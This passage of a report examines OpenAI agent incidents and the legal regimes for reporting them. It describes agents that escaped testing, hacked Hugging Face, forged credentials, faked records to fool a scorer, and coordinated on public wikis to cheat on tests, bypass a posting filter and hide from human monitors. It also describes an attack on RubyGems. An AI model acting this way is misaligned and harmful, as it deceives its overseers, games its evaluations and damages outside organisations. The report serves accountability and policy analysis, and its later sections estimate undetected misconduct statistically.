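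METR's defense is reasonable for a first investigation of this kind, and publishing the terms let readers see what METR had not examined. But an investigator who needs a company's permission and hopes to be invited back is poorly placed to find out whether that company ignored warnings.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

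Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited, so only the law's category for models that deceive their developer could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's requirements one at a time in July, before the METR findings were available.

**Deception.** This condition requires that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so by trying to pass OpenAI's evaluation with stolen information, but they also thought the agents might just have used every available means to complete a task. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything.

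The faked records that METR found strengthen the case for deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but this defense is weak because OpenAI uses the scorer to judge its models. A better defense is that the agents escaped mainly by exploiting software flaws, which can defeat a control without deceiving anyone. However, they also forged an administrator's credential, which may count as deception.

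The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking against an assigned target, not to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore considered this requirement arguably met. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better.

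**Catastrophic risk.** The incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest requirement to satisfy. The agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but copying private datasets and code is far less serious than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage the law addresses. OpenAI could also argue that it already knew how well its models could hack, so the attack did not demonstrate any increase in risk.

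An incident must meet every requirement, so Snow's conclusion was defensible. But he spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked records. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its 15-day reporting period ended on August 4. During that period the company had the transcripts that could help show whether its models had deceived it, and the state had no power under SB 53 to demand them.

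Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

### The argument under EU law

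Herbosch and Bastians argue that the EU AI Act required a report, and note that OpenAI disclosed the events to the European AI Office.

The European test is easier to apply because it concerns harm that has already occurred, and serious harm to property is enough to meet it. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, and the company had to rebuild the compromised machines. People can disagree about whether that was serious harm to property, but they do not have to decide what it implies about the risk of mass casualties.

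Herbosch and Bastians warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One possible reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Two models took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers, although OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards in the test. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the hacking. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it owed no report.

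### The state attorneys general

State attorneys general can investigate a company whether or not it was required to report an incident. On August 4, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand more information. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General et al., 2026) cited news coverage, including a Reuters story that OpenAI had taken a week to notice the attack.

The states had little other information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the company had been testing it internally.

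Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, which it announced on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The Attorney General's text defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any incident that month in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to a computer, account or network. This wording is useful because it covers intrusions that Alabama did not yet know about, though it might not cover an unrelated incident from May.

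California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served his own subpoena on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state can therefore pursue OpenAI over what it told the public even if the company had no duty to report the hack.

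The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improper gains, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total will depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the defendants would together owe $400,000. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to a company of its size.

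### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". His press release gave the number as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

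If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had kept about two-thirds of the incidents from the public. But the complaint's introduction does not define "lost control" or give the period or severity of the 80 incidents, and Xinhua does not explain how the state counted the 27. The definition could change the numbers a great deal. An agent that briefly reached a blocked website might count as a loss of control, and the Hugging Face attack might count as one incident or several.

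The figures also do not show that OpenAI broke SB 53, since a loss of control can fall far below the law's reporting threshold. But they suggest that the public accounts were incomplete. The larger figure came from OpenAI itself, and it became public because a state investigated after the Hugging Face attack, not because of a required incident report.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outside parties. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are accurate, the state has a count of the incidents but cannot judge how dangerous most of them were.

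OpenAI responded that it was working to address misaligned model activity and that the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The second claim has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But other developers having the same problem does not explain why OpenAI would withhold details from investigators. OpenAI also had not announced every incident that affected outsiders. The public learned from Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in May.

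## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki: an incident found by outside researchers

In late August 2026, a small group of researchers searched the public internet for AI agents that were doing things their developers had not authorized. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had been almost dormant for years. The agents, which were OpenAI's, had started posting in May and used the pages to share answers and ways to cheat on their tests.

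Reuters broke the story on September 4, the day the researchers published their findings (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later. Neither the company nor any regulator had announced it before then. The wiki's moderator had noticed the posts in June and deleted them as spam.

### A search for sites that agents could write on

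Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, led the search. They wanted to know whether agents other than those that attacked Hugging Face in July had left evidence online.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the researchers' method. A developer may let an agent read web pages but block it from posting. But on some old websites, a visitor can change a page just by requesting a special address, which a filter may treat as reading. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software had this weakness. Its list included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it named UseModWiki, a program from the early 2000s. DseWiki apparently ran on UseModWiki or a variant of it.

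DseWiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Few people were around to notice the agents, but thousands of new edits, which might have blended in on a busy forum, were obvious once someone looked.

The earliest edits the researchers found date from May 11, when agents tested links on a practice page for UseModWiki. Agents began posting on DseWiki on May 24, and the moderator first cleaned up after them on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. When they noticed the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on another topic on July 1 and 2.

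The agents had to answer research questions within a time limit. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they were allowed to read the web, but OpenAI had tried to stop them from posting on it. They wrote on wikis anyway. According to Willison, one agent also found a way to send blocked requests through OpenAI's filter to a server that held data it was looking for, and shared the method with the others. Some of their messages discussed how to hide from human monitors. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the website itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called this attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

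### Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

The researchers had no inside access to OpenAI, so they had to infer who ran the agents from the wiki's content and public server logs.

Thirteen thousand edits in a week is more than one a minute, day and night. People could hardly have typed them by hand, but an ordinary spam program could post as quickly. The case that AI agents wrote them is still strong, because the posts dealt with the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests, and their authors adapted to the moderator's deletions. However, this evidence does not show which company ran the agents.

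About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". These names are weak evidence by themselves, because anyone can choose such a name and language models sometimes get their own developer wrong. However, a hoax would have required thousands of posts on a site that almost nobody read.

ICTbusiness reported that about 98.5 percent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This concentration suggests that most of the edits had a common source. It does little to show which Azure customer that was, because OpenAI sometimes uses Azure but so do many other organizations.

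The visits by OpenAI staff are the strongest evidence that the company knew about the agents. Reuters reported that employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode, though they may simply have heard about it. But the agents also stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to known OpenAI web addresses, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. An outsider would have had little reason to visit such an obscure site and no power to stop the agents. However, the test might have ended at the same time by chance, and the burst of edits in July shows that any shutdown was incomplete.

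Each piece of evidence has another possible explanation, but few explanations fit all of the evidence. OpenAI then confirmed that it ran the agents.

### What OpenAI knew

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted.

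OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison called this denial "quite narrow". It covers only the lawyers, leaving open whether anyone else resisted a wider inquiry, and it does not address the claim that officials kept the wiki secret. The insiders' account also has limits. Reuters did not name them, and staff may honestly disagree about whether a lawyer who wants a narrower investigation is obstructing it.

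The researchers' evidence suggests that some employees knew even earlier. If visits by OpenAI staff led to the shutdown on June 22, those employees had seen the wiki more than ten weeks before the public heard of it. The insiders' account could still be accurate, because officials may have learned later than the staff who stopped the agents. OpenAI's leaders had also been slow to learn of the message board that its agents used before the July break-in.

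OpenAI said, reasonably, that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. But two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. In its public statement in September, OpenAI described the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It compared the case to others it had disclosed and said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki activity.

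Willison wondered why OpenAI would hide something when the evidence was already on public websites. One possible answer is that the evidence had been there since May without anyone outside the company connecting it to OpenAI.

### More than ten other sites

After the researchers published examples of the agents' messages, other people could search for similar ones. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that by September 9, six groups of investigators had found traces on more than ten other sites.

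Many investigators looked for strings of data from the German wiki that also appeared elsewhere at about the same time. A long, unusual string is good evidence of a connection because two unrelated users are unlikely to produce the same one. Investigators also matched usernames and looked for posts about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer was in Iowa. These clues are weaker, since usernames can match by coincidence and other people also study cancer in Iowa. In some cases, investigators could also trace the activity to Azure.

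The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for high school students, two Polish tech workers' personal websites, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that Vanderbilt's public statistics page showed that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. These requests recorded the agents' queries in a log that anyone could read.

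Those queries concerned crime statistics published by the FBI. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that agents had collected access keys that people had accidentally exposed online and used them to get the data. The researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database, because the statistics were public and almost anyone could obtain a key. Reuters also judged that the messages on the additional sites did not amount to hacking and were in some ways closer to spam.

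The investigators counted different numbers of sites. Andrew Yoon of the California nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23 with credible finds, and DeGraff found messages on at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim, but most investigators agreed on a core set of sites.

Some variation in the site counts is to be expected because the investigators used different methods. An investigator who requires an identical string will count fewer sites than one who accepts a similar username. The count also depends on whether a "site" means a wiki or a host. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, so a list of wikis would be longer than a list of hosts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had counted at least 14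 sites, but that much of this was unconfirmed and most of the finds could not be traced to any company.

Yoon and Von Arx both said their totals were incomplete, and Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." A search that starts with text from one wiki finds agents that were working on the same tasks or used the same names. It will probably miss agents with different tasks, and it cannot find messages on private pages or pages the site's owner has deleted.

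Leitner said OpenAI had not contacted him, although DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the company's agents. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting the sites' owners. It said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

### The RubyGems attack

On September 11, Von Arx and two colleagues linked OpenAI to a more damaging incident at RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share software packages written in Ruby. On May 12, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team had announced a "major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts while its staff dealt with the attack.

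RubyGems detected the attack and told the public within hours, but did not know who was responsible. In July, Hugging Face also did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials. OpenAI sent RubyGems no such message, according to the researchers, and the attack went unexplained for four months.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the evidence linking the packages to OpenAI. Many had "oai" in their name, author field or e-mail address, and a language model seemed to have written the code. The packages also retrieved the same kinds of files as the wiki agents had, using similar tricks. Willison found this similarity the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Identifying the agents in the wiki incident had therefore made it easier to identify them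 in the RubyGems attack.

The researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). Many of the packages collected public data from British government websites, apparently for another research task. It is unclear whether the agents obtained any keys. It was July before RubyGems fixed the flaw they had tried to use.

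OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company was still investigating on September 15. The agents' assignments may well have been harmless, but this is a poor defense, because the way the agents carried them out forced RubyGems to close registration.

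### Whether either incident was reportable

On September 7 a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. He would not say when it was filed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A June filing would suggest that the reporting system had worked without the public seeing it, while a filing after September 4 would suggest that OpenAI told the regulator only after the researchers had made the incident public.

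Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 18) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The article also says that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. This contradicts Regnier's statement, and the article does not explain the difference. OpenAI probably did file a report on the wiki, because confirmation from a named official is better evidence.

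If so, OpenAI reported the milder incident but not the more serious one. It may have reported the wiki incident as a precaution, without accepting that the law required it to. It could also argue that it had not yet confirmed the most serious claims about RubyGems.

The AI Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to one of the harms the Act lists. The agents stole nothing on the wiki, and the only clear loss was the time people spent cleaning up. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither of the likely categories in the EU's code of practice, which are security breaches and serious harm.

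There is a stronger case for reporting the RubyGems attack because it interrupted a service that many programmers use. But the registry closed temporarily and only to new accounts, whereas the Act requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible. The agents might have done serious harm with stolen keys, but nobody has shown that they got any. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be, and suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly.

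OpenAI might also argue that the duty did not apply to these agents. Article 55 covers models placed on the market, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the wiki agents ran on such a model. Herbosch and Bastians raised the same problem with unreleased research models. In October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

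Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. He is very likely right about California's law. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but cheating on questions about cancer statistics hardly demonstrates a higher risk of mass casualties.

On September 16, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment more quickly and disclosed further cases. The framework may reveal more incidents, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to disclose in cases the law does not cover.

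### Comparing promises with release documents

The Midas Project looks for violations in different public evidence, comparing a developer's published safety commitments with the documents the developer issues when it releases a model. This can reveal a broken commitment before any harm occurs. It can also reveal a violation of SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

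In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level, and that the release documents showed OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

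Both sides relied on OpenAI's own documents, so they disagreed mainly about what the framework meant. OpenAI's explanation implies that it wrote a rule outsiders could easily misread, while the Midas Project's account implies that OpenAI reinterpreted the rule after it became inconvenient. To settle this, a regulator would have to read the text and ask OpenAI how it had understood the rule before the release.

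The method works only if the developer publishes accurate information that may embarrass it. OpenAI did so in September when it published evaluations showing that the written reasoning of its new model, Astra, revealed much less about possible misbehavior than before. But a false statement in a release document may match a developer's commitments. Developers can also avoid this kind of complaint by making vaguer commitments.

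### Which failures leave public traces

Outsiders could find the wiki because the agents communicated on a public page. How much outsiders can learn about other failures depends on whose computers store the evidence.

| Type of failure | Where the evidence is | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents post on a public wiki or text-sharing site | page histories, sometimes public server logs | anyone who knows what to look for |
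| Agents upload packages to a software registry | the packages and the registry's logs | the registry's staff, then researchers |
| Agents break into another company | the victim's private logs | the victim |
| Agents take over the developer's own systems | the developer's logs | the developer |
| A model fakes records in an internal test | the test transcripts | the developer |

Public traces have an important advantage over evidence from an investigation that a company controls, because outsiders can check and extend the findings without the company's permission. Von Arx's group published its data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database the same day. The METR and Redwood Research investigators, by contrast, had worked on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. But the traces show only what the agents did in public, so they cannot establish what instructions OpenAI gave the agents or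 how training produced the behavior.

Some failures leave no evidence that outsiders can find, so outsiders depend on the company or someone who works there to report them. The public knows that agents breached OpenAI's own systems because the company disclosed it, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. If a thief copied a model's weights and kept them private, any evidence would be only in the developer's logs.

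GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and AI developers' own announcements. Because several jurisdictions already require reports, it infers that existing rules have important gaps. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* in late November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after agent breakouts.

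Even public traces may become harder to find. Site owners delete spam, and server logs may not last. Researchers recognized these agents partly because so many put OpenAI's name in their usernames, which they didn't need to do. Agents that used ordinary names and posted less often on busier sites could look much like human users.

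## How much goes undetected, and what that does to a penalty

The failures in the preceding cases all came to light eventually, so they cannot show how many others remain hidden. But researchers have estimated what share of corporate fraud, price-fixing and harm to hospital patients goes undetected. These estimates matter for reporting duties because a company considering staying silent will weigh the penalty against the chance of having to pay it.

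### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose a company reports 60 crashes to a regulator in one year. The police, working separately, record 50 crashes of the same company's cars, and 30 crashes appear on both lists. The company therefore reported 30 of the 50 crashes that the police knew about, or 60 percent. If the police list is a fair sample of all the crashes, the company also reported about 60 percent of the total, which gives this estimate:

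total = (company's list × police list) ÷ crashes on both lists = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different crashes, so about 20 appear on neither.

Ecologists use the same method to count wild animals. They trap some, mark them, release them and trap again. They use the share of marked animals in the second catch to estimate the share of the population they caught the first time. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, lists the conditions for this to work: the population must not change between the two catches, the catches must be independent, and every animal must have the same chance of capture.

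Crashes rarely meet the last two conditions. A severe crash is more likely than a minor one to bring the police and to set off an airbag, which alerts the carmaker. Suppose there were another 100 minor crashes in the example that neither the police nor the company heard about. The lists and the estimate of 100 would not change, but the true total would be 200 and the company would have reported only 30 percent. If two lists tend to contain the same events, reporting looks more complete than it is.

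The estimate can also be too high. If drivers who have called the police don't bother to tell the carmaker, fewer crashes will appear on both lists. With an overlap of 15 instead of 30, the estimate doubles to 200. Clerical errors have the same effect, because a wrong date or an incomplete vehicle number can make one crash look like two.

A company that knows which records the regulator will check can manipulate the estimate. Suppose there are 100 crashes and the police record 50 of them. The company reports those 50, adds 10 others and leaves out the remaining 40. All 50 police crashes are now on both lists, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 50 = 60, and the company seems to have reported everything. A regulator can make this harder by not announcing which records it will use.

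Ormosi applied a more elaborate version of the method to cartels, groups of competing companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. He treated successive periods of European Commission enforcement from 1985 to 2005 as rounds of trapping, and looked at how often the Commission caught the same firms again. He concluded that it discovered fewer than one in five cartels. He regards this figure as an upper limit, because firms that the Commission never caught are missing from his data and are probably better at hiding.

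Only an AI developer's own logs record its internal failures, so nobody has a second list to check them against. California's figures for OpenAI, more than 80 losses of control compared with 27 public disclosures, don't include incidents that OpenAI failed to notice.

For agents that reach the outside world, the victims' records could form a second list, but victims often cannot tell whose agents they are dealing with, as RubyGems could not for four months. The searches for OpenAI's agents on public websites came closer to producing independent lists. Two groups counted 18 and 23 sites, and someone could apply the formula to the overlap. However, many investigators searched for text from the same German wiki, so their lists would tend to contain the same sites and the estimated total would probably be too low.

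### Hospital reports and patient records

An authority can also make the second list itself. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for hospitals by checking patients' medical records for evidence of harm and then asking the hospitals what they had done about it.

The inspector general's reviewers examined the records of 770 randomly chosen patients who had left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly serves people over 65. They found 299 "harm events", such as infections and dangerous bleeding caused by the patients' care. The inspector general then surveyed the hospitals about each event and received answers about 266.

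Hospitals' incident reporting and other monitoring systems had no record of 49 percent of the patient harm events. The inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had recorded another 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely recorded the remaining 94 events.

The law required hospitals to report 15 of those 94 events to a federal infection database, a state authority or both. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The federal database received four of the nine reports it should have had, and the states received one of eight. Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to a state had contributed to patients' deaths.

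The sample is very small. A 95 percent confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 12 to 62 percent, so the result shows that underreporting is common but does not measure it precisely. The inspector general also counted events as unreported if the hospital did not know whether it had reported them.

The inspector general applied the reporting rules only to events that the hospitals had recorded. Hospitals were unlikely to report a reportable infection that their systems had missed, so probably less than a third of all reportable events reached an authority. An earlier review, published in 2012, checked every event its reviewers found, whether or not the hospital had recorded it. Hospitals had to report 35 of those events to a state and reported at most three.

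One hospital did not report a gut infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers established that it had developed more than three days after admission. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals explained that staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46 percent of the cases missing from their systems, and that the hospital did not normally record events of that kind in 18 percent. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

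Hospitals have improved at noticing harm. In the inspector general's first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, their systems had recorded only 14 percent of events. But the reviewers could find only what doctors and nurses had written down, so a mistake that nobody noted in the patient's record would be missing from both the hospital's incident reports and the reviewers' count.

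### Corporate fraud after the collapse of Arthur Andersen

No inspector can read every file in a company that may be committing fraud, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used an event that suddenly put some companies under much closer scrutiny than others.

In late 2001 an accounting scandal broke at the energy company Enron, and it destroyed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen and now had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old problems. Journalists and investors were looking too. Dyck and his colleagues compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

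The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of the clients' fraud. If both assumptions are true, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is the rate of exposed fraud among other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's former clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 2 percent of other companies and 6 percent of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one in three.

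| Type of misconduct | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 29 percent |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34 percent |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 47 percent |
| Cases in which the financial regulator took accounting enforcement action | 52 percent |

Their best estimate is that 33 percent of frauds are detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It combines the first two types, which a new auditor would be most likely to find. The extra scrutiny surely did not expose every fraud, so the true share detected is probably lower.

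The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies is the more vulnerable one. If they were more dishonest, the calculation would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing Andersen's clients with other companies in the years before the collapse. They included two scores that predict manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts, which do not depend on anyone having caught it. Andersen's clients were no worse on any measure. The two groups also did not differ significantly from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded.

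These are good checks, but they rest on few cases, with only 21 frauds in the category that auditors helped expose. Most of the "frauds" are also allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent.

### What the duration of cartels shows

The most widely quoted estimate of a cartel's chance of being discovered is 13 to 17 percent a year. It comes from Bryant and Eckard's *Price Fixing* (1991), which used data on 184 federal convictions from 1961 to 1988 to study how long known American cartels had lasted. If cartels have the same chance of ending every year, their average duration can be used to calculate that chance. Cartels that last six or seven years on average, for instance, have roughly a 15 percent chance of ending in any one year.

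But a cartel can also end because its members quarrel or the market changes. Harrington and Wei show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that the figure combines the chance of collapse with the chance of discovery, and that these data cannot separate the two. Suppose 10 percent of cartels collapse each year without help from the authorities. A total of 15 percent then requires a yearly chance of discovery of only about 5.6 percent for the rest, because 0.90 × 0.944 = 0.85.

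Bryant and Eckard wrote that a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year was "at most" 13 to 17 percent. Later writers often dropped the "at most", and some treated the yearly chance as the share of all cartels that are caught. Harrington admits that he used the figure wrongly in his earlier work. The data on how long cartels lasted are consistent with authorities eventually catching almost all cartels or almost none.

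None of these estimates can substitute for the probability that an AI developer would be caught withholding an incident report. The one-third figures for fraud and for hospital reports also match only by coincidence, since the first is the share of frauds that someone exposed and the second is the share of required reports that hospitals filed. But the research does show that regulators should not assume they know about nearly all violations, even in fields with auditors, inspectors and decades of enforcement.

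### When silence is cheaper than reporting

The standard economic model of breaking the law comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. He assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. Applied to a company with an incident to report, this requires only three quantities:

- *g* is what the company gains by staying silent, for example by avoiding a delayed product launch.
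- *p* is the detection probability.
- *F* is the penalty if an authority finds out.

If the company stays silent, it gains *g* and has a chance *p* of losing *F*. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, so the company profits on average from staying silent if *g* is greater than *p* × *F*.

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by hiding an incident. Under California's $1 million maximum penalty, a 10 percent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of at most $100,000. Even if detection were certain, the developer would still be at least $19 million better off by staying silent, provided it kept the gain. It might keep the gain if it had already launched the product or signed the contract that a report would have endangered.

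The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a developer with $30 billion in turnover. At that level, the expected fine exceeds the $20 million gained by staying silent once the detection probability is above about 2.2 percent (20 ÷ 900). The table also includes the $70 million that Honda paid over its missing early-warning data.

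| Penalty | Expected penalty at *p* = 1% | Expected penalty at *p* = 10% | Detection probability needed to deter a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | none is high enough |
| $70 million | $700,000 | $7 million | about 29 percent |
| $900 million | $9 million | $90 million | about 2.2 percent |

The European figure is a ceiling, and the Commission may impose much less. If it fined this developer 5 percent of the maximum, or $45 million, the necessary detection probability would rise to 44 percent. The penalty also depends on how an authority counts violations. In California, a company that hid 20 reportable incidents to protect the same $20 million could face up to $20 million in penalties, enough to cancel the gain if detection were certain.

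The model also explains why lawmakers may prefer large fines to frequent inspections, since inspectors cost money and fines bring it in. A 10 percent chance of paying $200 million and a 1 percent chance of paying $2 billion give the same expected penalty, but the second needs far fewer inspections. Becker saw limits to this strategy, such as that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict. A company also cannot pay more than it has.

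He cited a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty of detection deters offenders more than severity does. In his model, this would mean that offenders like taking risks. His evidence was about serious crimes such as robbery and burglary, so it is weak evidence of how a company's lawyers behave. But the manager who decides to stay silent may respond more to certainty for another reason. The shareholders will pay any fine that comes several years later, and the manager may have left by then.

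### Detection over several years

A violation that goes unnoticed this year may be discovered later. If the chance of discovery is 15 percent each year, the chance of escaping discovery for five years is 0.85 to the fifth power, or about 44 percent, so the chance of discovery within five years is about 56 percent.

Misreading the cartel figure could lead a lawmaker to set a penalty too low. If the chance of discovery over five years is 56 percent, a $70 million penalty has an expected value of about $39 million, enough to deter a $20 million gain. But if 15 percent is the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason, and the yearly chance of discovery is 5.6 percent, the five-year chance of discovery is about 25 percent. The expected penalty then falls to about $17 million, which is less than the gain from staying silent.

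Delay also weakens the threat of a penalty. A company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year would treat a 56 percent chance of being fined at some point in the next five years like a 43 percent chance of being fined today.

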